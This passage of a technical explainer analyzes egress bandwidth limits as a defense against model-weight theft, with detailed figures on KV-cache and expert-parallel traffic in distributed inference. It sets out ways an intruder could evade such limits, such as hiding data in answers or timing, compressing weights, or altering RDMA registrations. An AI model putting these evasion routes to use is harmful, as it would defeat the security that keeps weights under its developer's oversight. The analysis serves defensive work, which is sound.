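# Fast links between AI inference servers and the boundary that protects model weights

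## Why a limit on output can protect weights, and how a model is served on many machines

An AI model's weights are the matrix entries that training produces, and a large language model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's monitoring and safeguards. Developers protect weights mostly with ordinary computer security, such as access controls and hardware keys. A limit on output can also protect weights because they are so large, a defense that works for few other secrets.

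A parameter usually takes one or two bytes, so a model with 400 billion parameters at one byte each fills 400 gigabytes, and one with a trillion parameters at two bytes each fills two terabytes. The text a model produces is much smaller. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token of English takes about four bytes. A service that generates 100,000 tokens per second across all its users therefore needs to send out 400 kilobytes per second. A thief who controlled every server and could use all of that outgoing capacity would need 58 days to move two terabytes, compared with 40 seconds over a single network link of 400 gigabits per second.

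An *output limit* uses this difference as a defense. It caps how many bytes may leave the servers per second or per day. The cap has to be enforced outside the servers because an intruder who controls a server also controls any counter running on it. The cap lengthens the *copy time*, the time a full set of weights needs to pass through the exit, from seconds to weeks or longer. This gives the defender a chance to notice the copying, though it does not keep intruders out.

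### Greenblatt's proposal and his odds

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, developed the idea in the 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He expected that people in security already knew the basic proposal, and added detail on how much data a model would have to send out and how to reduce that amount. He estimated about a 25% chance that the proposal would give a cheap and strong guarantee, meaning that attackers could not get the weights out without defeating the data center's physical security. He estimated about a 60% chance that compression and upload limits would be a useful line of defense even without such a guarantee. These are one informed person's guesses. Greenblatt said he was not a security expert, and no expert had reviewed the post.

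The strong guarantee requires the inference servers to send out less data over the model's whole service life than the weights contain, so that even a thief who used every outgoing bit could not get a full copy. Whether this is possible depends on how many tokens the model generates per parameter, which Greenblatt named as his main uncertainty.

Greenblatt argues on economic grounds that the ratio might be low. If a developer's best model were going to process far more tokens in service than in training, the developer would do better to spend more on training a better model. Tokens in service should therefore exceed training tokens by a factor of 10 or 100 at most, and perhaps fall below them. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, an influential rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data, a model reads about 20 training tokens per parameter. Greenblatt concluded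 that the numbers of service tokens and parameters might be similar, which assumes the low end of his range. At the high end, there are 2,000 service tokens per parameter, and the scheme works only if most of them are prompt tokens, which do not need to be sent out, or if compression is very good.

The compression he proposed uses a second, weaker model whose theft would not matter much. An inner data center holds the strong model, an outer one serves users, and both hold the weak model. For each token of the answer, the weak model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A method called arithmetic coding then uses about −log₂(p) bits to encode a token with probability p, so a token with 93% probability takes about a tenth of a bit and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten bits. The outer data center runs the same weak model, so it can reverse the coding and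 recover the text exactly.

Greenblatt thought an average of 0.1 bits per token was plausible in the optimistic case. In the post's experiment, Fabien Roger used the small open Pythia models and got below one bit per token when the strong model always chose its most likely token. Compression improved with scale, but 0.1 bits looked unachievable without further measures, such as training the strong model to be predictable to the weak one.

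At such rates, a packet's headers can be larger than the data it carries. Greenblatt imagined one message carrying ten tokens for each of 128 queries, which takes about 128 bits at 0.1 bits per token. The standard headers of a single internet packet take at least 320 bits. He therefore assumed a purpose-built protocol, and noted that the defender must also keep an attacker from hiding data in the overhead or in the timing of messages.

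He supposed that a future GPT-6 would write a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of eight billion people. That makes 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens, or about ten terabytes at 0.1 bits each. He projected that the model would be 100 terabytes, ten times the size of the output. This reassuring margin depends largely on the projected model size. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic described the weights it protects as "multi-terabyte". If a model were five terabytes, the same output would be twice the size of its weights.

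Greenblatt later found the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers, OpenAI in particular, had moved toward smaller models that use more computation on each answer, and a smaller model is quicker to copy. He guessed from its speed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had around 100 billion parameters in total. But the same trend also helps the defender, because these models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a service can usually keep the reasoning inside and send only the answer.

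An output limit that misses the strong guarantee by a moderate factor can still help protect the weights, since a thief can rarely use all of the permitted output. Faking a large volume of customer traffic for months would leave a lot of evidence, and hiding data inside real answers tends to make them worse, which users notice. The defender can also keep reshuffling the weights. A transformer, the design behind most language models, computes the same function if its neurons are permuted consistently, so pieces copied on different days would not fit together without extra work by the thief. But a thief can compress the weights before sending them, which shortens the copy time by some constant factor. And no output limit stops an intruder from using the model on the servers where it runs, or someone from walking out with a disk.

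Greenblatt's proposal caps uploads from the data center as a whole rather than from each server, which is its most important detail for servers joined by fast links. In his strongest version, the building has a single entrance for people, power and cables. The outgoing cable physically cannot carry data at high rates, and several independent monitors count what passes through it. Approved researchers who use the model heavily work in an intermediate data center next door, and the links into and out of it are also capped. Traffic among the machines that hold the weights never passes through a counter. A *weight-holding zone* is such a set of machines and links inside the output limit, including every machine that holds weights.

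### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic has put limits on outgoing data into use. In May 2025 it activated a tier of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with more than 100 new security controls. Most followed established practice, but Anthropic singled out its "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls as more experimental. These restrict the flow of outgoing data, or egress, from the computing environments that hold the weights. When bandwidth use looks unusual, security systems can block the suspicious traffic.

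Anthropic did not present the limits as tight. It expected to reach, "over time", rates low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. The work had already improved detection and response, because engineers had to learn what traffic was leaving and why before they could cap it.

Anthropic described the controls again in its Risk Report of February 2026, which assesses the dangers from its own models. The report's list of ten notable measures begins with egress controls, which it describes as network-level restrictions "making large-scale exfiltration of multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". This claim is much weaker than Greenblatt's guarantee. Anthropic also excluded two groups from the attackers ASL-3 is meant to protect against: nation-state attackers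 with capabilities such as chains of previously unknown software flaws, and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) covers the next edition, which still lists egress limits among ten controls. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether egress limits are among them.

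Anthropic does not give the cap in bytes per second or name the machines inside it in any of these descriptions. Its plans point toward a stricter boundary. In 2025 Anthropic called egress controls a step toward air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, should those become necessary. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of completed items from its safety roadmap, outlines a follow-up project to try isolated networks on a small scale, with "green lines" for limited remote connections. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss in productivity, but it had postponed the matching physical security. Anthropic now plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". Doing so requires deciding what an inference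 system consists of, which takes some knowledge of how one works.

### One request, from prompt to answer

A user's prompt arrives over the internet at a gateway, which checks the account and passes the request on. Software splits the text into tokens, and a scheduler picks a *serving group*, the set of machines that will answer together. These machines do the arithmetic on accelerators, which are graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips with their own fast memory.

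In the first phase, *prefill*, the model reads the whole prompt at once. Every token passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each attention layer the model computes three vectors for the token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and uses the scores to mix the corresponding values. For the token at position t, with query q, keys k, values v and vectors of length d, the result is

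output(t) = Σ a(t,i) · v(i), summed over all i ≤ t,

where the weights a(t,i) are proportional to exp(q(t)·k(i)/√d) and add up to one.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the key and value at position i don't depend on anything after i and never change once computed. The server therefore stores them for every token and every attention layer in the *KV cache*. Without it, the model would have to process the entire conversation again for each new token.

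At the end of prefill, the model has a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks the first token of the answer. In the second phase, *decode*, the model produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. It computes a query, key and value for only the newest token, adds the key and value to the cache, and attends over the whole cache. The server then picks the next token, and the process repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. The server turns each token into text and sends it back through the gateway, usually as a stream, so the user receives only a few bytes per token.

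Prefill handles thousands of tokens in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. Decode does little arithmetic at each step but must read the weights and cache from memory every time, so operators process many users' requests together and each read of the weights serves all of them. Because the two phases work best with different settings, and often different numbers of chips, many operators run them on separate machines, an arrangement called *disaggregated serving*. The prefill machines send the finished KV cache to the decode machines, and for a long prompt the cache can be gigabytes in size. Prefill and decode use the same model, so both groups of machines hold the weights.

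Large models span several machines even without this split. Nvidia's H100 accelerator, released in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a typical server has eight H100s. Two terabytes of weights would fill 25 of these chips, more than three servers, before counting users' caches. Newer chips hold several times as much, but operators also spread models out for speed, since more chips can read more memory at once. *Tensor parallelism* splits each layer's matrices over several accelerators, which exchange partial results at every layer. *Expert parallelism* distributes the sub-networks ("experts") of a mixture-of-experts model over several accelerators. Each token passes through only a few experts, and its data must be sent to the accelerators that hold them. Both methods require the chips to exchange data many times for every token they produce.

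### Two networks with different jobs

Ordinary networking is too slow for this because the operating system on each side handles the packets and typically copies the data between its own memory and the program's. *RDMA* (remote direct memory access) avoids that work. A program registers a region of memory with its network card and gives the other machine the region's address and an access key. The other machine's card can then read or write that region directly. The operating system helps set up the connection but is not involved in individual transfers. On suitable hardware, the region can be in an accelerator's own memory, so a KV cache can move from chip to chip without passing through either server's main memory.

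A firewall or traffic counter in the server's operating system therefore normally misses RDMA transfers entirely. An output limit enforced outside the servers is less affected, because it has to measure traffic at a switch or cable anyway.

The *back-end fabric*, the fast network that connects accelerators, carries most of this traffic. It uses either InfiniBand, a networking technology designed for supercomputers, or Ethernet with RDMA support. A common design gives each accelerator its own 400-gigabit-per-second network card (50 gigabytes per second), so a server with eight accelerators has a total of 400 gigabytes per second. Accelerators also have even faster direct links within a server and, in newer systems, across a whole rack.

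The *front-end network* is the ordinary network that carries requests and answers, along with storage and management traffic. Operators often keep it physically separate from the fabric. Servers usually load their weights over it when they start up, so it also has to move terabytes in a reasonable time. Answers use only a small fraction of its capacity, and unless someone imposes a cap, a thief could use the rest to copy the weights out. This network is an obvious place for an output limit, because a strict cap on outgoing data would still allow large transfers inward and small ones outward.

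The fabric has no such gap between the bandwidth that serving requires and the bandwidth that theft requires. A link that can deliver a long prompt's KV cache in a fraction of a second can deliver two terabytes of weights in about a minute, and a cap low enough to prevent the copy would stop the service. A reviewer who checked each server would not find a narrow exit. Greenblatt's cap at the edge of a data center avoids this problem only if every fast link begins and ends inside that edge. If servers must exchange gigabytes per second to answer a request, "narrow output" needs a definition that states which set of machines it covers.

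## Measuring the traffic between prefill and decode machines

Prefill is limited by arithmetic speed, and decode by memory bandwidth. When both phases share the same chips, one user's long prompt can interrupt everyone else's answers, and the operator needs enough chips for the peak demand of either phase. *ARK* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) credits DistServe and Splitwise, two research systems from 2024, with giving each phase its own pool of accelerators. With separate pools, every request's KV cache has to cross the network before the decode machine can continue the answer.

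Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi chatbot, helped bring the design into large-scale production with its Mooncake system. Operators can now get the design ready-made in the open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang. NVIDIA's Dynamo and llm-d, an open-source project with engineers from IBM, Red Hat and NVIDIA, coordinate such programs across a cluster and are built around the split.

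Some services are better off not splitting prefill and decode across machines. vLLM's *Disaggregated Prefilling (experimental)* states that the split does not improve throughput and recommends it for controlling delays. NVIDIA measured a 22% gain in output for 8,000-token prompts on a small model, but almost none for prompts of 1,000 or 2,000 tokens. The chipmaker AMD advises operators to start with both phases on the same machines and separate them only once they visibly interfere with each other. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether a service splits the phases at all.

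### One transfer, step by step

Serving programs hand the transfer to a library, usually NVIDIA's open-source NIXL or Mooncake's transfer engine, through a plug-in called a connector. Each machine registers its KV-cache memory for RDMA before any request arrives. In vLLM, the machines exchange keys and addresses the first time a decode machine connects to a particular prefill machine.

A request then goes through the following steps in vLLM's default arrangement, which vLLM's *NixlConnector Usage Guide* and Kannan, Schour and colleagues, in *Networking for Distributed Inference in llm-d*, both describe:

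1. A proxy receives the request and sends the prompt to a prefill machine.
2. The prefill machine computes the KV cache and stores it in fixed-size blocks, usually of 16 tokens, which may lie anywhere in its cache memory. It returns the block numbers and its own network address to the proxy.
3. The proxy forwards the prompt and these details to a decode machine, which reserves blocks of its own.
4. The decode machine's network card reads the blocks directly from the prefill accelerator's memory into its own accelerator's memory. It skips any blocks the decode machine already holds.
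5. The decode machine notifies the prefill machine, which frees its blocks. If the decode machine has crashed, the prefill machine frees them when a lease runs out, after 30 seconds by default.
6. The decode machine generates the answer and streams it back through the proxy.

The decode machine starts this transfer, so engineers call it a pull. In a push, the prefill machine starts the transfer. NVIDIA's *Disaggregation* describes a push in SGLang. The decode machine first sends the prefill machine the starting address of its own memory. For each request, the decode machine then reserves space and sends the page numbers, and the prefill machine writes the cache into those pages. Both designs are widely used. vLLM pulls by default and offers push as an option. Mooncake pushes, according to AMD's *PD disaggregation*, while AMD's own MoRI library pulls.

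The timing also varies. A model computes its cache one layer at a time, so a prefill machine can send each layer's part while it works on the next. Mooncake does this, and if the network keeps up, the transfer is almost finished when prefill ends. vLLM's default connector waits until prefill is complete, then sends the same number of bytes in a short burst, as fast as the link allows. The whole transfer then adds to the *time to first token*, the user's wait before the answer begins.

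The first token is a single integer, so its transfer is trivial, but the frameworks differ in how they handle it. *Performance Comparison Of Transport Mechanisms For LLM KVCache Transfers* (Salim, Bitar and colleagues) reports that vLLM discards the token that prefill produces and generates it again on the decode side. When vLLM hands its caches to TileRT, a separate decode program built for speed, the prefill machine does supply the first token (vLLM, 2026). Either way, a prefill machine has almost no text to send to users, and nearly everything it produces goes to another machine that also holds the weights.

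The cache usually travels over the back-end fabric, while the block numbers can use the front-end network. In racks where direct accelerator links join 72 chips, SGLang recommends sending the cache over those links instead, so a counter on the RDMA network would not record the transfer.

### What each machine can reach in the other's memory

An RDMA access key covers an entire registered memory region, and a transfer can start and end anywhere inside it, as NVIDIA explains in its introduction to NIXL. NVIDIA advises programmers to register a few large blocks because each registration is slow.

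In vLLM's default design, a decode machine reads directly from the prefill machine's working cache. It uses block numbers to find the current request's data, but if the key covers the entire cache, the network card does not stop it from reading other blocks. If the prefill machine pushes the data instead, it has comparable write access to the decode machine's cache.

*HAWK* (2026), a system that runs prefill on GPUs and decode on a different type of AI chip, exposes less. The prefill machine copies each finished cache into a separate RDMA buffer and sends the decode machine the cache's size and position. The decode machine reads from that buffer, then the prefill machine releases the space. This requires an extra copy, which vLLM's connector is designed to avoid.

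None of these arrangements needs to expose the weights, because the connectors register cache memory. However, the software on each server decides what to register, so an intruder who controls the server can change what it registers. NVIDIA also lists moving weights between machines, to start new servers quickly or rearrange a model, among NIXL's main uses. A large transfer of weights over the fabric can therefore be routine, which makes it a poor alarm signal.

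A defender also can't count on data flowing in one direction. In vLLM's optional two-way mode, the decode machine keeps the cache of a conversation for up to eight minutes. When the user sends another message, the prefill machine reads that cache back from the decode machine and computes only what is new. Prefill and decode machines aren't in fixed pairs either. In llm-d, every decode machine can connect to every prefill machine, and new machines join without a central directory.

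### How large a KV cache is

An attention layer performs several attention calculations in parallel, and each of these "heads" works with its own short vectors. In grouped-query attention, a common design, several heads share one set of keys and values. The number of shared sets, or KV heads, determines how much the server must store:

cache size = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per value

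The factor of two counts keys and values. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. With 16-bit values, which take two bytes each, one token needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or 320 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). A prompt of 32K tokens, meaning 32,768, produces a cache of 10.7 gigabytes. The text of that prompt is only about 130 kilobytes, so the cache is some 80,000 times larger.

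For the larger Llama-3.1-405B, Lin and colleagues give 504 KB per token, while *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives 516 KB. Both figures stand for 516,096 bytes, but Lin and colleagues use binary units. Their 48 GB for a 100,000-token prompt is also in binary units, and is about 52 GB in the decimal units used for network speeds.

Model developers have shrunk the cache, mainly to save memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses *multi-head latent attention*, which stores one compressed vector per token and layer instead of separate keys and values. That vector has 576 entries, while Llama-3.1-70B stores 2,048 entries per token and layer. With 61 layers and two bytes per entry, DeepSeek-V3's cache takes 70,272 bytes per token. *KV-LTM* (2026) points out that serving software loses this saving if it stores the decompressed keys and values.

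*Hybrid attention* goes further by keeping a growing cache in only some layers. The other layers hold a fixed-size state or look back over a limited window of recent tokens. Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, keeps a growing cache in only seven of its 27 layers.

| Model | Attention design | Bytes per token | Cache for 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | Grouped-query | 516,096 | 16.9 GB |
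| Llama-3.1-70B | Grouped-query | 327,680 | 10.7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent | 70,272 | 2.3 GB |
| Kimi Linear | Hybrid, with latent | 8,064 | 0.26 GB plus a fixed state |

The 2026 models continue the trend. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines compressed and hybrid attention with 8-bit storage for most values. At a million tokens, its cache is about 2% of the size needed for ordinary grouped-query attention with eight KV heads. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also shares cache entries between layers and stores the main cache in 4-bit values. Because these design choices affect cache size, a reviewer can't rely on a bytes-per-token figure from a different model, even one of similar size.

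### How fast prefill produces it

The size of one cache does not determine the speed of the link. A machine that takes ten seconds to read a prompt can send its cache over a much slower connection than one that takes half a second. The *KV rate* accounts for this by dividing the size of the cache by the time prefill takes to produce it:

KV rate = KV cache size / prefill time

The KV rate is usually given in gigabits per second (Gbps). If the link out of a busy prefill machine is slower than the machine's KV rate, finished caches pile up and the accelerators eventually wait.

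In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University measured the rate for six open models. They used SGLang to run each model on a server with eight H200s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 with more memory. The last column below gives the total for 64 such servers (512 accelerators), all reading 32K-token prompts.

| Model | Parameters | 1K tokens | 8K | 32K | 128K | 512 H200s at 32K |
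|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 229 billion | 4.94 Gbps | 32.87 | 59.93 | 47.82 | 3.8 Tbps |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 4.12 Gbps | 22.42 | 33.35 | 21.50 | 2.1 Tbps |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 4.13 Gbps | 6.28 | 8.25 | 7.47 | 0.53 Tbps |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 309 billion | 0.82 Gbps | 2.85 | 4.66 | 4.71 | 0.30 Tbps |
| Kimi Linear | 48 billion | 1.19 Gbps | 2.29 | 3.87 | 4.88 | 0.25 Tbps |
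| Ring-2.5-1T | 1 trillion | 7.27 Gbps | 4.47 | 2.59 | 1.46 | 0.17 Tbps |

*Prefill-as-a-Service* gives the totals for MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ring-2.5-1T, and the other three follow from the same multiplication. The first two models in the table use grouped-query attention in every layer, and the other four are hybrids. At 32K tokens, Qwen3.5-397B has a quarter of the KV rate of its smaller predecessor, Qwen3-235B.

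A longer prompt can lower the rate. The cache grows in proportion to the prompt, but full attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so attention time grows with the square of the prompt length. For MiniMax-M2.5, the rate is higher at 32K tokens than at 128K. Ring-2.5-1T has its highest rate at the shortest length, probably because its fixed-size state makes up most of the data when the prompt is short.

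Ring-2.5-1T is the largest model in the table but has the lowest rate at 32K tokens, because its attention design keeps the cache small and a trillion-parameter model takes a long time to read a prompt. This helps a defender, since the model with the most weights to steal needs the slowest links. But even 170 Gbps could carry two terabytes in about a minute and a half. Moonshot and Tsinghua consider such rates low enough to place prefill and decode in different data centers.

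The measurements also depend on the hardware. Faster chips shorten prefill without shrinking the cache, which raises the KV rate. Figures from H200s therefore probably understate the rates of the same models on newer accelerators. Sparse attention, where each token attends to only some earlier tokens, also raises the rate when it reduces computation but keeps the whole cache.

### Agents that send the same context again

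The Moonshot and Tsinghua measurements assume that the prefill machine computes the entire prompt. With coding agents, which call tools and add each result to a long conversation, the prefill machine often keeps the cache of earlier turns and computes only the new tokens. The decode machine for the next turn may still need the entire cache.

Yoon and Yu (2026), in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, studied this case with records of 4,300 coding sessions. The median step that fit within the model's limit had 66,700 tokens of context and only 1,100 new tokens. They estimated prefill times for Llama-3.1-70B on four H100s by fitting a model to their own measurements. In the median turn that moved to a new decode machine, each accelerator had to send 28.6 gigabytes per second during prefill, or about 229 Gbps. The four together would send 915 Gbps, 15 times the rate of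 MiniMax-M2.5, with half as many chips.

This is the demand during one turn's prefill, so it can't be scaled up directly to an average for a whole cluster. But it shows that the routing policy can affect traffic more than the model does. If the scheduler keeps returning a conversation to the same decode machine, most of its cache is already there. In Yoon and Yu's simulation of this policy, the cache was missing on only 7.6% of turns. Mooncake and DeepSeek's serving system instead choose the decode machine by load and send the full cache every turn. A reviewer who knows only the model and the typical prompt length could misjudge the traffic by more than a factor of ten.

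Yoon and Yu also analyzed a week of production records from one application at the Chinese cloud company Alibaba. In a typical hour, the average transfer took 1.1 times as long as prefill, so even a transfer that started at the same time as prefill would have finished after it.

### What happens without RDMA

NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Inference Communication Guide* reports that users waited about 98 seconds for the first token when the transfer fell back from RDMA to TCP, the ordinary internet transport protocol, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 seconds with RDMA. NVIDIA concludes that production services need RDMA and warns of a slowdown of 200 to 500 times without it.

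The 98 seconds was measured, but NVIDIA derived the RDMA figure from InfiniBand hardware specifications. NVIDIA did measure RDMA on Amazon's cloud network, using Llama-3.1-8B and 8,000-token prompts. Splitting prefill and decode across machines added only 37 milliseconds to the time to first token, and the transfer speed was about 9.6 gigabytes per second. At that speed, transferring the full cache of roughly one gigabyte would take 109 milliseconds, so the two results are inconsistent unless the decode machine already held part of the cache or stored it in a smaller format.

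NVIDIA's TCP result is also unusually low, at about 100 megabytes per second, less than 1% of what a 100 Gbps link can carry. When Kannan and colleagues tested several transfer libraries over TCP on a 100 Gbps link, the popular UCX library moved data between accelerators at 0.55 gigabytes per second, while a newer one, UCCL, reached 4.9. Salim and colleagues used real network cards with simulated accelerators, and filled a 100 Gbps link with TCP by avoiding copies in the receiving machine's memory. Their RDMA test reached only about 45 Gbps, which they attribute partly to the particular card.

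So the service needs a fast link, and RDMA is the most common way to use one efficiently. A security reviewer shouldn't treat the absence of RDMA as evidence that outbound bandwidth is low, because the same cable and switch may carry nearly as much over TCP with tuned software.

Well-configured RDMA uses almost all of a link's capacity. Kannan and colleagues measured 49.5 gigabytes per second on a 400 Gbps InfiniBand link, 99% of the theoretical maximum. The 10.7-gigabyte cache from the earlier example would cross it in 0.22 seconds. *SMARTGEN* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on rented cloud servers with slower, 25 Gbps networking, sending the cache for 48,000 tokens took 6.5 times as long as computing it. AMD's serving software will not start a split service over TCP unless the operator overrides the check.

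Capping the output of such a link at 10 Gbps would delay the 10.7-gigabyte cache by more than eight seconds, and two terabytes could still cross the link in under half an hour.

### Sending only part of the cache

Decode can use just a small part of the cache. *SAC* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, which selects the earlier tokens each new token attends to, used only 21% of the cache with a context of 128K tokens and an answer of 1,000 tokens. Existing RDMA systems fetch the whole cache before decode begins.

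Luo and colleagues therefore send the important entries first. Their system learns from sample prompts which positions the model tends to use, and sends those entries during prefill. The decode machine requests other entries when it needs them, and the rest follow whenever the network is idle. This method reduced the time to the second token by up to 4.3 times. It helps little with an output limit, though, because the full cache still crosses the link if the answer is long enough.

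*OasisKV* (2026) considers leaving the full cache on the prefill machine or in remote memory and fetching blocks as they become active. That can reduce the total traffic, but the fabric then has to stay available while the answer is being generated, which would make it harder to open the link briefly for one transfer and then close it.

Compressing the cache reduces the traffic but can slow prefill. In *AnchorKV* (2026), the prefill machine shrinks the cache about 20-fold before sending it, and prefill takes 12% to 30% longer. An operator with fast links has little reason to accept that delay. Yoon and Yu cite earlier work in which compression was slower overall than sending the raw cache once links exceeded 50 to 110 Gbps. A defender who wanted lower-bandwidth links would probably have to ask for compression on security grounds.

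Operators may also use the savings to carry more traffic. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) argues that total demand depends on how many requests run at once and how long their contexts are, and that smaller caches let a fixed link serve more requests. Even if the load stayed the same, a 20-fold reduction would leave the 512-accelerator MiniMax-M2.5 cluster with 190 Gbps of cache traffic, about 60,000 times the text output of a service that generates 100,000 tokens per second.

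## Measuring the traffic between machines that share one copy of a model

Machines that share one copy of a model exchange data at nearly every layer for every token, whereas a KV cache crosses the fabric once per request or once per turn of a conversation. The machines mostly send *activations*, the vectors that one part of the model computes and the next part needs. How much they send and how far it travels depend on how the operator divides the model.

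### What each kind of parallelism sends

With tensor parallelism, the accelerators have to add up their partial results in an operation called an all-reduce before any of them can continue. A standard layer needs two all-reduces, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so each token needs 160 all-reduces. Each all-reduce combines vectors of 8,192 two-byte entries, or 16,384 bytes. With the common ring method, each of eight accelerators sends 1.75 times that amount per all-reduce. Each accelerator therefore sends 4.6 megabytes per token, and the group sends 37 megabytes.

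At 50 tokens per second, the group has to finish an all-reduce every 125 microseconds on average, and the computation between all-reduces has to fit in that time too. Operators therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server, or inside a rack with direct accelerator links. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes groups of only four accelerators, half a server, to limit communication overhead.

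Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a run of consecutive layers. Each machine sends one vector per token to the next, and the last returns the chosen token to the first. This traffic is light enough for ordinary network cards to carry between racks. But if Llama-3.1-70B were split in half across two machines and processed 10,000 prompt and answer tokens per second, the link between them would carry 1.3 Gbps. At that rate, the link could carry the model's 140 gigabytes of weights in 14 minutes.

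Operators can divide the work differently in each phase. LMSYS (2026), the organization behind SGLang, served Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 with pipeline parallelism in prefill and context parallelism in decode. In context parallelism, each accelerator keeps part of a conversation's cache, and the group merges its attention results at each layer.

Expert parallelism has the least predictable traffic. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small router picks a few experts for each token. *A Fast, Programmable GPU-to-CPU Invocation Layer for GPU-Initiated Communication* (2026) describes the two exchanges that then take place. *Dispatch* sends the token's vector to the accelerators that hold those experts, and *combine* returns their outputs to the token's source and adds them up. The choice of experts changes with every token and layer, so any accelerator may need to reach any other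 within a few microseconds, and a defender can't limit communication to certain pairs of machines.

| Method | Example | Exchanges per token | Data per token | Usual extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Llama-3.1-70B on 8 accelerators | 160 | 37 MB | One server, or a rack with direct links |
| Pipeline | Llama-3.1-70B in two halves | 1 | 16 KB | Can cross racks |
| Expert | DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | Up to about 10 MB | Dozens of servers, or one rack with direct links |

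### The expert traffic of DeepSeek-V3

The 10 megabytes for DeepSeek-V3 come from a short multiplication:

7,168 values × (1 + 2) bytes × 8 experts × 58 layers = 9,977,856 bytes

The technical report confirms that the model's vectors have 7,168 entries and that all but the first three of its 61 layers are mixture layers. Each mixture layer has 256 routed experts, of which the router picks eight per token. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, dispatch uses 8-bit values to save bandwidth, and combine uses 16-bit values to preserve accuracy.

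The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token's ID fits in 17 bits, or roughly two bytes. The machines exchange up to five million times as much data as they need to output. If the service sends each token as four bytes of English text, the ratio is 2.5 million.

The actual traffic depends on the layout. Some experts may be on the accelerator that already has the token, which saves a transfer. In prefill, DeepSeek limits each token's experts to four servers. It sends the vector to each server once over InfiniBand, then forwards it inside the server over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct accelerator link. The outputs return by the reverse route and are partly summed on the way, so at most 5 megabytes per token cross between servers. In decode, DeepSeek sends the vector directly to each of the token's experts for speed. It also treats the *shared expert*, which processes every token,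 as a ninth destination, and the maximum rises to 11.2 megabytes. DeepSeek-V3 can also draft an extra token at each step and then check it. Rejected drafts add traffic without producing text.

Later models haven't reduced this traffic much. *DeepSeek-V4* still reports a total of three bytes for each value sent to an expert and back. Kimi K3 sends narrower vectors to more experts. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) models Kimi K3 with 93 layers, 16 experts per token and vectors of 3,584 entries. If every layer were a mixture-of-experts layer and used DeepSeek's number formats, each token would generate 16 megabytes of traffic.

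Link speed limits how fast a model can generate tokens. DeepSeek calculated this limit for accelerators that each hold one expert and process 32 tokens at a time. Over a 400 Gbps card, dispatch and combine take about 121 microseconds per layer. DeepSeek doubles this because it alternates two batches, which gives 14.76 milliseconds per token over 61 layers, or 67 tokens per second for each user. Real systems are slower, and *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports 36 tokens per second with batches of 32 on 64 H100s with links of the same speed.

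Capping each accelerator's link at 10 Gbps would lower DeepSeek's theoretical maximum speed to less than two tokens per second. The weights of DeepSeek-V3, 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, could still cross one such link in nine minutes.

DeepSeek has also calculated when extra bandwidth stops helping. Its V4-Pro model needs one gigabyte per second of bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations per second to hide communication behind computation. An accelerator that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second would therefore need about 163 gigabytes per second. A defender could use this rule to argue against links faster than the service needs, but even at 163 gigabytes per second, a terabyte of weights would cross the link in about six seconds.

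### DeepSeek's service and later deployments

DeepSeek's technical report gives the smallest set of machines that could run each phase at the end of 2024. Prefill needed four servers with eight accelerators each, and decode needed 40 servers, or 320 accelerators. The accelerators were H800s, a version of the H100 with NVLink slowed to comply with export rules. Each accelerator had its own 400 Gbps InfiniBand card.

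By early 2025, DeepSeek had reduced the decode unit to 18 servers. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* repeats the company's production figures: 73,700 input tokens per second per prefill server, including tokens already in a cache, and 14,800 output tokens per second per decode server. At 10 megabytes per token, a decode server would send up to 148 gigabytes per second to its peers, more than a third of what its eight cards can carry. At two bytes per token, it would contribute only 30 kilobytes per second to the service's output. At the rate of its ordinary expert traffic, a single server could send out the whole model in under five seconds.

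Other operators have since run DeepSeek's models at higher speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a service running on 96 H100s, and vLLM reports tests on H200s joined by InfiniBand. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs MI325X* gives results for a newer system, in which direct links join all 72 accelerators in a rack. The last column below is each speed multiplied by 10 megabytes.

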